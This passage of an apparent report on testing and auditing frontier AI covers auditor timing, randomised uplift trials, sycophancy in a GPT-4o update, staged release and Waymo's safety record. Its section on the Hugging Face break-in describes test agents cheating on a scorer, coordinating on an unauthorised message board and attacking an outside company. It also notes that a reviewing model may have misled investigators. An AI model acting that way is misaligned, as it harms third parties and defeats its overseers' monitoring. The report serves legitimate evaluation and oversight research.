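| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and announce a dated plan for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring in minimum internal standards for the controls, and try to have an independent committee of the board meet to check compliance |

The commitments remain voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The existing deadlines don't cover what auditors may see or publish, so a company could meet the December deadline whether its auditor has unrestricted access or reads only a few documents.

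The timing is also awkward because the companies hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An audit that began on 1 January would at first have no agreed standard for judging the controls, though the auditor could use the time to learn the company's systems. If the work then took as long as METR's, it would finish around 20 March, by which time a company that releases a model every ten weeks would have released a new one.

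Skilled evaluators may be harder to find than money. Giving each of the six companies a resident team the size of METR's would take 36 evaluators who understand frontier models and have no stake in the companies. METR, SecureBio and the government institutes would recruit from the same small group. Brundage and colleagues warn that the field has to grow quickly without losing quality, or audits will become a formality. They propose accrediting auditors, setting up a body to oversee them, making rules to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and requiring cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. A company that chooses its own auditor by 31 December will do so before any of these safeguards exist.

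### Where limited time should go

With so few evaluators, the timing of their work matters. The European code of practice and the AEF-1 standard favour a fixed period before release, usually 20 business days. Anyone can check whether a company kept to the period, every developer faces the same rule, and testers see something close to the final model and its safeguards. If the results are bad, the company can still postpone the release.

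Outside testing shortly before release can come too late because, as Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed out, a model can do harm before it is released. If outside testers had been given the four weeks before Claude Mythos Preview's announcement in April, they would have started after Anthropic's 24-hour review in February, when the company had already made its decision about internal use.

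Hobbhahn would therefore have outsiders test the model during training. The drawback is that the model keeps changing, so an ability missing in March may appear in April. Anthropic lists sudden changes with scale among the limits of its risk report. Tests during training are most useful for finding bad behaviour that the developer can correct and for deciding whether staff may use the model, but they are weak evidence that the final version lacks an ability.

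Outsiders also need to know that a training run is happening and that a checkpoint is worth testing, which they would learn from a continuous audit of the company. Brundage and colleagues argue that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers change models and the software around them. They would combine occasional deep reviews of what changes slowly, such as governance, with automated monitoring of what changes quickly and extra reviews after a release or a serious incident. Each finding would be published with the conditions under which it holds, and would lapse when those conditions are no longer met.

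The eleven-month classifier gap supports this approach. Several models came out during that time, so pre-release tests had more than one chance to find it. An auditor who regularly checked whether the classifiers covered the traffic they were meant to cover might have found it in the first month. If a company releases a model every ten weeks and outsiders get four weeks to test each one before release, then 60% of the time no outsider is testing anything.

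Continuous access also makes auditors less independent. Auditors who share offices with the staff for years may come to see things as the company does, and the company will offer some of them jobs. They also learn more and more that they can't publish, which worsens the problem of opaque judgement that Cotra raises. The remedies that Brundage and colleagues suggest, such as disclosing financial ties and giving regulators the unredacted report, would help with both problems, but the December commitments include none of them.

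The largest share of outside effort should probably go into continuous access. It is the only arrangement that covers internal use and faults in how the company operates, and it makes the other kinds of testing faster. A resident auditor who already knows the systems can have tests ready when a promising checkpoint appears, and doesn't spend the first week of a testing window getting the software to work. The arrangement works only if the auditor can publish criticism without losing access, which so far depends on the companies' goodwill.

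Having an auditor inside the company would not remove the need for a fixed testing period at the end. When the UK institute could not verify GPT-5.5's repaired safeguards, such an auditor could have confirmed that OpenAI made the repairs, but someone would still have had to attack the safeguards to test whether they worked.

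## Experiments with people

Even an auditor with full access to a developer's records can't tell from them whether a beginner could grow a virus with the model's help. That depends on whether the beginner asks the right questions, notices wrong answers and can do the lab work. Whether a model makes workers faster, or its users lonelier, also depends on what people do with it. To test whether a model helps people with a task, researchers run an uplift trial, in which they randomly assign people to work with or without AI. If people chose instead, the more able or more motivated ones might choose AI, and their results would make it look more useful than it is.

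### The calendar of a trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners in a biology laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit research organisation, ran the trial in the summer of 2025. According to METR (2026), it took four people over a year of dedicated work and cost $1.9 million.

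| Step | Time | What can be ready in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Design and piloting | Months for a new trial, weeks for a repeat (estimate) | Tasks, success criteria, grading methods |
| Ethics review | Weeks to months (estimate) | Approval of a plan that allows for newer models |
| Recruitment and training | Weeks to months (estimate) | A waiting list, though some people will drop out |
| Running the trial | Eight weeks for Active Site | Nothing |
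| Analysis and publication | Almost six months for Active Site | The statistical plan and most of the code |

Most of the preparation for a trial doesn't need the new model. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run such trials and found that the field is starting to build standard libraries of tasks and reusable testing software. METR says that adding another model is straightforward once researchers have recruited the participants, and suggests that a trial could run continuously, with new participants joining as new models come out.

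The running time is much harder to shorten. Cells take days to grow no matter how many staff the laboratory has, and beginners need time to make mistakes and try again. Even if everything else were ready and the analysis took only two weeks, a trial like Active Site's would take ten weeks, and by then the developer might have released a newer model.

### Novices in a laboratory

Active Site recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. It let 77 of them use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The other 76 could use only the internet. Everyone got four hours of training in using AI, and then had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks without human help.

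The tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. Together they imitate the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones. The staff who graded the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

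Before the trial, the researchers had chosen one main outcome, which was whether a participant completed all three core tasks (cells, DNA and virus).

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
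| A typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The difference in the main outcome was not statistically significant. The interval is so wide that AI could have done anything from cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The trial is therefore not good evidence that these models helped beginners through the whole sequence, but it doesn't show that they were useless.

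Some secondary results favoured AI. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. The difference in cell culture success was just short of significance among all participants (*P* = 0.059) and significant among those who attended regularly (*P* = 0.025). The second result is weaker than it looks because the researchers tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, which makes a significant result more likely to occur by chance.

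Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed the step. This suggests that AI helped people get started and get further, even if few finished. The estimate for a typical task also suggests that AI helped, but the researchers designed that analysis after seeing that few people had succeeded. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

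The models changed during the trial. Participants started with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, among others, and got GPT-5 for about the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days. By the time the paper came out on 18 February 2026, newer models had replaced these as the latest releases: Opus 4.5 and then Opus 4.6 from Anthropic, Gemini 3 from Google, and GPT-5.3-Codex from OpenAI.

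### How many people a trial needs

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Suppose 5% of beginners succeed without AI and 10% succeed with it. This difference would matter a great deal for safety, since AI would have doubled the number of beginners who can do the work. By convention, researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the effect and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of people needed in each group is then roughly

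*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. With *p*₁ = 0.05 and *p*₂ = 0.10, the formula gives

*n* = 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025 ≈ 430.

The trial would need about 860 people, more than five times as many as Active Site had. In a laboratory with room for 153 people at a time, it would take six rounds of eight weeks, or 48 weeks. Six laboratories of that size could finish it in eight weeks if there were enough staff to run them.

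Active Site had expected 18.8% of people to succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. Far fewer people succeeded, and at the actual success rate the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Researchers can recruit fewer people by measuring a more common outcome. The same formula gives 55 people per group to detect an increase from 25% to 50%. But common outcomes are usually early steps, such as keeping cells alive for a week, and a beginner who can do that may still be far from making a virus.

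Developers have also run much smaller trials before releasing a model, typically asking participants for written plans instead of laboratory work. In Anthropic's trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, the models helped beginners plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and the results contributed to its decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. A trial of eight to ten people can detect only very large effects. If three of five people succeeded with AI and none of five succeeded without it, the difference would not be statistically significant.

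### Developers who thought they were faster

Programmers can do many similar tasks, some with AI and some without, so a trial can compare each person's work under both conditions. This takes far fewer people than comparing separate groups. It wouldn't work for Active Site's tasks, because someone who had learned to grow cells with AI couldn't unlearn it before trying without AI.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes such a trial, which METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well. For each task, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

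The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%.

The same doubt applies to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff estimated for themselves in 2026. They may well be much faster, since the models have improved greatly, but their own impressions are a poor measure of how much faster.

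METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Taken at face value, these results don't clearly show that AI saved time.

METR thinks its results probably understate the benefit of AI. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and these were probably the tasks where it would have saved the most time. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. Some developers worked on something else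 while the AI was running, which made it hard to measure how long a task had taken.

Both trials took months, but the second gave a much less reliable result because the tools had become more popular. METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, or a return to fixed tasks. Fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing which tasks to leave out, but would be less like their real work.

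### Four weeks with a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by researchers from MIT and OpenAI on how chatbots affect their users' wellbeing. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that causes harm.

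After the four weeks, participants were slightly less lonely on average but socialised slightly less. Neither change can be attributed to the chatbot, because every group used one. Holidays or the time of year could have had the same effect.

The random assignment does support comparisons between kinds of chatbot. After allowing for time spent with the chatbot, people who used either voice version were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who used text, although these advantages faded among heavy users. Compared with letting people choose any topic, assigning them personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but reduced dependence.

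The most worrying finding is that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. It is also the hardest finding to interpret, because participants decided for themselves how long to talk. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier anyway may have turned to the chatbot more. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to assign the amount of use at random and include a group that used no chatbot.

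On average, participants talked to the chatbot for only about five minutes a day, so the trial can't reveal much about someone who talks to one for hours a day over a year. A developer could run a four-week trial between two releases if it had recruited the participants in advance. It takes at least a year to establish whether a year of heavy use harms people, and the model will probably have changed several times by then.

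### Faster substitutes

Because trials are slow, developers mostly rely on quicker evidence, such as experts' opinions or a model's scores on test questions. Trials can be used to check this quicker evidence.

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the main result of Active Site's trial.

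| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median forecast) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters (median forecast) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

All three groups expected AI users to do much better than they did. Four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true success rate of roughly 2% to 13%, so even the superforecasters' 16% was too high. But the trial doesn't clearly refute the superforecasters' view that AI would about double the success rate, since its interval for the ratio of success rates with and without AI goes up to 2.62. The virologists, who knew the most about laboratory work, were the furthest off on how many beginners would succeed.

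Experts' predictions were even worse for METR's first trial of developers. Economists predicted that AI would cut the time developers took by 39%, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%, but AI increased the time. Two trials are too few to conclude that experts always overestimate AI, and Parry and colleagues point out that models' benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected.

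Results on question sets also suggested that AI would help much more than it did in the laboratory. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners hard biology questions and computer-based tasks, with or without models from about the same period as those Active Site used. Beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Active Site's estimate for a typical laboratory task was 1.42 times, and the true figure is probably no higher than 2.62. Accuracy on questions and success in a laboratory are different measures, but a safety team that used the first to predict the second would have greatly overestimated how much AI helped.

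Part of the gap comes from the user. Zhang and colleagues found that the models often scored higher alone than beginners did with a model's help, so beginners were failing to get the models' best answers even in written tests. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although one could have helped a model spot what had gone wrong. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, cites practitioners, most of whom thought that participants in safety trials should be trained in AI or already know how to use it. An attacker who is better at using AI might get considerably more help from the same model.

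Question sets are also becoming less useful for comparing new models. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many biology tasks no longer show recent progress, although some hard ones still do.

Tests with simulated users would be faster than tests with real ones. MATS's *Active Site*, a description of research projects for fellows, proposes a simulated laboratory based on the records of real participants. An AI agent could play a beginner, choose each next step, and get a result based on what happened to similar people in the real trial. If the simulation worked, researchers could use it to test each new model on release.

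Researchers could test the simulation by building it from the 2025 data and checking whether it predicts the results of Active Site's 2026 novice study. One successful prediction would be encouraging but limited evidence, because the simulation would be based only on the mistakes that earlier participants made, and a better AI model may lead people to try things that nobody in the data did.

### How long a trial's result lasts

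A trial that finds a large benefit from AI remains relevant to later models. If one model helps beginners make a virus, a more capable one without safeguards probably will too. A trial that finds no benefit is much weaker evidence about later models, because those models may not make the mistakes that held participants back.

That seems to have happened with Active Site's result. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI for the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces and a method of joining them before starting the laboratory work. In the AI group, 60 people requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones, but many had also requested wrong pieces. In their last attempts, only 29 used both the right pieces and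 the right method, and 12 of these succeeded.

The success rate of the practical work was therefore 12 in 29 (41%), not the 12 in 56 (21%) that the original analysis implied. Bad advice had stopped many people who might otherwise seem to have failed for lack of practical skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions.

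If all 60 people had received correct advice and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task, twice as many as did. This estimate is probably too high, because the 29 who made the right choices may also have been better at the practical work, and it covers only one of the three core tasks. Still, it makes the 2025 result weak evidence that a model released in late 2026 gives beginners little help.

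A trial on hacking went out of date even faster. RAND, a research organisation, ran it for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reported the results on 28 May. Half of the 157 participants could use AI, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest of three simulated attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical skills, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

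By the time these results came out, Claude Mythos Preview had already taken over the institute's simulated company network without human help. A person using that model without safeguards would need far less skill than RAND's participants did. Half of the participants with AI also had requests refused, so the trial measured the combined effect of the models and their safeguards, and it can't show how much the models would help someone who had got past the safeguards.

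Some of the evidence from an old trial remains useful when new models appear. Active Site's internet-only group showed how many beginners succeed without AI. Experts had disagreed about this figure, and it doesn't depend on any model. Researchers can also put participants' old questions to a new model within days and check whether its advice is better. This can show that an obstacle has gone, but not how many people would then succeed.

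METR proposes running large trials about every six months and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on each model in between. If a trial found that a model was more dangerous than the developer had estimated from those tests, the developer would tighten its safeguards. METR says developers should build these stronger safeguards in advance, because a good filter can take months to develop. The plan assumes that a few months of extra risk are tolerable and that the developer can still change the safeguards, so it doesn't suit models with downloadable weights.

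## What only use reveals

Even the largest trial reaches far fewer people than a model's first week in use. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week in the spring of 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If a model seriously harmed one user in 100,000 each week, a week-long trial with 10,000 users would have about a 90% chance of containing no such case. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate that high would take a trial of 300,000 users with no cases. Among 500 million users, the same model would seriously harm 5,000 people a week.

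How soon a rare failure comes to light depends on how much people use the model and on whether anyone is looking. If a failure has probability *p* on each task, people give the model *v* tasks a day, and someone notices a share *s* of the failures, the average wait for the first noticed case is

1 / (*p* × *v* × *s*) days.

At ten million tasks a day, a failure that affects one task in ten million happens about once a day. If monitors and users notice only one case in a hundred, they take a hundred days on average to notice the first. The gap in Anthropic's classifiers went unnoticed for eleven months, although people were using the models throughout.

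Other problems depend on how people respond to the model, so they would not appear however many tests were run. The delays in the table are rough estimates.

| What use exposes | Why tests tend to miss it | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rare failures | Too few runs, or the wrong tasks | Days to months, depending on the volume of use |
| New attacks | Attackers keep trying and learn from one another | Days for the first, then for as long as the model is available |
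| Harm that builds up in users | Tests last minutes and trials last weeks | Months to years |
| Effects on work and institutions | Millions of people and organisations have to adapt first | Years |

### An update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with an updated one. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

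The update's results were generally good on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and conversation. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and habits with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the launch tests measured sycophancy.

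OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch. Some said this one "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh this vague unease against good test results, and it launched the model on the strength of the results.

A larger A/B test would probably have produced the same wrong result. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test also relied partly on the same kind of ratings. People often like answers that agree with them, so both the training and the test were biased toward agreement. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

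The episode lasted five days. By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring the released model, OpenAI could clearly see the problem from user feedback and its own data. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI could move this fast because the change was obvious, many people saw it at once, and the model ran on the company's own servers. It also didn't wait to find out whether the update had harmed anyone. If OpenAI had published the model's weights, it could not have withdrawn the model, and a milder shift towards flattery might have pleased users for months without anyone complaining.

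OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was its testers' judgement. It also planned an optional "alpha" stage, in which volunteers would try some models and report on them before launch.

Such tests cover only known problems, and people's habits change. OpenAI admitted that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and that this use had not been a main focus of its safety work.

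### A break-in during testing

Testing a model is also a way of using it, and the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 happened while OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

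The design of the test contributed to the attack. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the way the task requires. Agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat, and within hours they could produce the right answer to any task. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how agents had obtained an answer, but the agents believed it would, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

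Testing one agent at a time could not have shown what these agents would do together. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them, and the ones that found the message board did things that none could have done alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that they spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems before the company cut them off on 13 July.

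Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They published their report on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack ended. They had time to establish which models took part, the order of events and what the agents wrote about their reasons. METR estimates that its records cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board during the attack.

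The report would have been much weaker if the researchers had spent only the two days originally planned. On their first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they got a broader set of almost 1,200 and learned that PHASEONE, a word in the messages that they had taken for a stage of a project, was an agent's name.

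Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, and reading everything themselves would have taken the researchers far longer than they had, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. Sol made errors that the researchers didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. Since Sol had also taken part in the attack, METR could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

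The seven questions OpenAI and METR had agreed on left out the ones that matter most for the next model. The researchers did not investigate whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also couldn't experiment on the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI has described agents using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and compromising the company's own systems after 13 July, but the investigation covered neither.

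OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't public. Some readers of the version on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, objected to calling the report independent. That seems too harsh on its factual findings, because METR said it had noted every redaction important to its conclusions. But METR also acknowledged worrying that the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and said this worry had affected its judgement in drafting.

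One investigation can't show how common such incidents are. METR has urged companies to log them systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Logs kept by several companies over several years could show whether such incidents are becoming more frequent.

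### What 270 million miles can show

Driverless taxis have a much longer public record than any frontier model. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. This is Waymo's own analysis, but the company publishes the data and takes its crash counts from reports it must file with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

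An outside study had broadly similar results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four areas, although they did worse than humans in one of them, Austin (Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026)). The study came out in July 2026 but covered only about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, a small and fairly old part of the 220 million miles that Waymo (2026) had reported by the end of March.

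Waymo's 271 million miles are too few to show whether its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Even with no deaths over that distance, the upper bound on its death rate would be about one per 90 million miles, which is roughly the rate for American drivers as a whole. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

Waymo began offering freeway trips to the public in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the company's account of the problems that occurred the following spring. In April, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones on six occasions. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures. A different problem occurred on 18 May, when seven cars in the San Francisco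 Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and had installed new software on all 3,871 affected cars by 29 June.

Public freeway trips resumed from 29 July. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from freeways after three of them had entered another construction closure (Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026)). Waymo stopped freeway trips in every city and issued a new recall. It was still working on the remedy when it announced the recall (Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026)). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

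The June software fix had therefore not solved the problem, and Waymo needed months of driving to find that out. The same may be true of an earlier update meant to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations came after that update, and NHTSA is investigating whether it failed.

Waymo combines the miles driven under all its software versions, because splitting them would leave too few crashes to compare. But each new version can introduce faults, and at first it has no record of its own. Suppose a new version runs on the whole fleet for a month and covers 17 million miles, the average monthly distance that spring. If it has 11 crashes with injuries, about as many as the old rate predicts, the 95% interval for its true rate runs from 0.32 to 1.16 such crashes per million miles.

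The top of that range is far below the human rate of 3.77, so one month is enough to show that the new version has fewer such crashes than people do on the same streets. But its true rate could still be 70% higher than the old version's, so a month can't show that it is as safe as the old one. Waymo's figures imply only about three serious-injury crashes in the whole record, so detecting a doubling of the serious-injury rate would take more than three years at that pace, and Waymo will have changed the software many times by then.

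Miles driven by earlier versions are stronger evidence about a new version's safety when the change is small and engineers know what it affects. They are also evidence of how well the company tests its software. If Waymo's pre-release tests correctly predicted that earlier versions would be safe, there is more reason to trust the same tests on the next version, as Waymo itself argues.

Both points apply less to frontier models, which change more between generations. If a developer releases a model every ten weeks, each one also has only ten weeks of use as the newest model.

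### Releasing in stages

A developer can release a model to a small group first, to gather evidence from use while limiting the harm. The group has to be large enough for failures to occur. If a model seriously harms one user in 100,000 each week, a release to 500 million users would produce about 5,000 cases in a week. A release to five million would produce about 50, which is enough for an attentive developer to notice. With only 50,000 users, probably nobody would be harmed that week, but the developer would learn almost nothing about the risk.

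In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The organisations were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June, the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use.

During those two months, outsiders learned more about what such a model could do. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, concluded that the ability to exploit software flaws had really jumped, to about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Anthropic also had time to prepare Fable 5's safeguards.

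The restricted release could not show whether those safeguards would withstand public use. Anthropic's partners had permission to use the model for security work, so they had little reason to try to bypass its filters. Within three days of the general release, the jailbreak found by Amazon's researchers had led to export controls and the model's suspension. Someone who finds a weakness during a restricted stage can also keep it secret until the model is widely available.

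The first users also differ from later ones. When security teams use a model to look for software flaws, their use provides no evidence about how it affects a lonely teenager who talks to it every night. Waymo had a similar problem with location. It resumed freeway trips in Phoenix first, but the construction closure its cars had entered before the November ban was in the Bay Area.

Staged release works best against failures that are fairly common, quick to appear and easy to recognise, like GPT-4o's flattery. A two-month stage can't reveal harm that takes a year to develop, or effects that arise only once most people in a profession use the model.

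### Harms that are slow to trace

Slow harms often reach the courts before researchers have settled what caused them. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, four months after Florida did. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms. The company points to what it calls "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

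A saved conversation can show what a chatbot wrote to someone, but not what would have happened to that person without the chatbot. Someone who is becoming delusional may turn to a chatbot because of the illness, and the chatbot may then worsen the illness or make no difference. Randomised wellbeing studies have so far lasted only weeks, and no ethics committee would let researchers assign vulnerable people to a chatbot suspected of encouraging delusions.

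Large numbers of users make individual cases even harder to interpret. About 9 in 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 45,000 of a chatbot's 500 million users would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect, and some of them would have talked to it beforehand. If the chatbot raised the risk by 1%, another 450 people would die, but researchers would struggle to distinguish that increase from ordinary differences in suicide risk between people who use chatbots and people who don't.

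To find slow effects on users' health, researchers would need to follow many people for years, combining information about their health with information about their chatbot use. Health services hold the first and developers hold the second. A sudden change of model during the study could help, because researchers could compare the same users before and after it. The GPT-4o update was such a change, but OpenAI reversed it within days. That was right for users, but it left little time for slow effects to appear.

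Courts decide whether a company is responsible for what happened to particular people. They can order the company to hand over records that researchers rarely see, so lawsuits may eventually improve the evidence. But a verdict or settlement would not show how often a chatbot harms its users.

Effects on work and institutions are the slowest to appear, because employers, schools and courts change their habits over years. In November 2026, almost four years after ChatGPT's release, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict (Axios, *1m+ missing jobs*). They attribute the gap to companies not hiring, rather than to layoffs, and name AI as a possible cause.

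No test of a model could have predicted that number, and it is still hard to say how much of it is due to AI, since interest rates and pandemic hiring also affected these jobs. Researchers would like to compare companies that use AI with similar ones that don't, but companies without AI become harder to find as it spreads, just as METR struggled to find developers who would still work without it.

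## Emergency authorisation of medicines, vaccines and tests

Medicines and vaccines can also have effects that appear only after long or widespread use. Regulators normally keep a new product off the market until its developer has tested it for years. In an emergency, people may die waiting, so the law lets regulators authorise some products on less evidence. Researchers have followed up many of these decisions, and the results show which kinds of missing evidence mattered.

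### What the law requires

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally approves a drug only if well-controlled studies provide "substantial evidence" that it works. An emergency use authorisation is temporary, revocable permission to use a product on less evidence. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017) lists the four legal criteria. The disease must be serious or life-threatening, and the evidence as a whole must make it reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective". Its known and potential benefits must outweigh its known and potential risks, and there must be no adequate, approved and available alternative.

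The US health secretary must first declare that circumstances justify emergency authorisations, but the emergency need not have begun. In August 2025, for example, the secretary made a determination about a potential emergency involving New World screwworm, a parasitic fly, according to FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization*.

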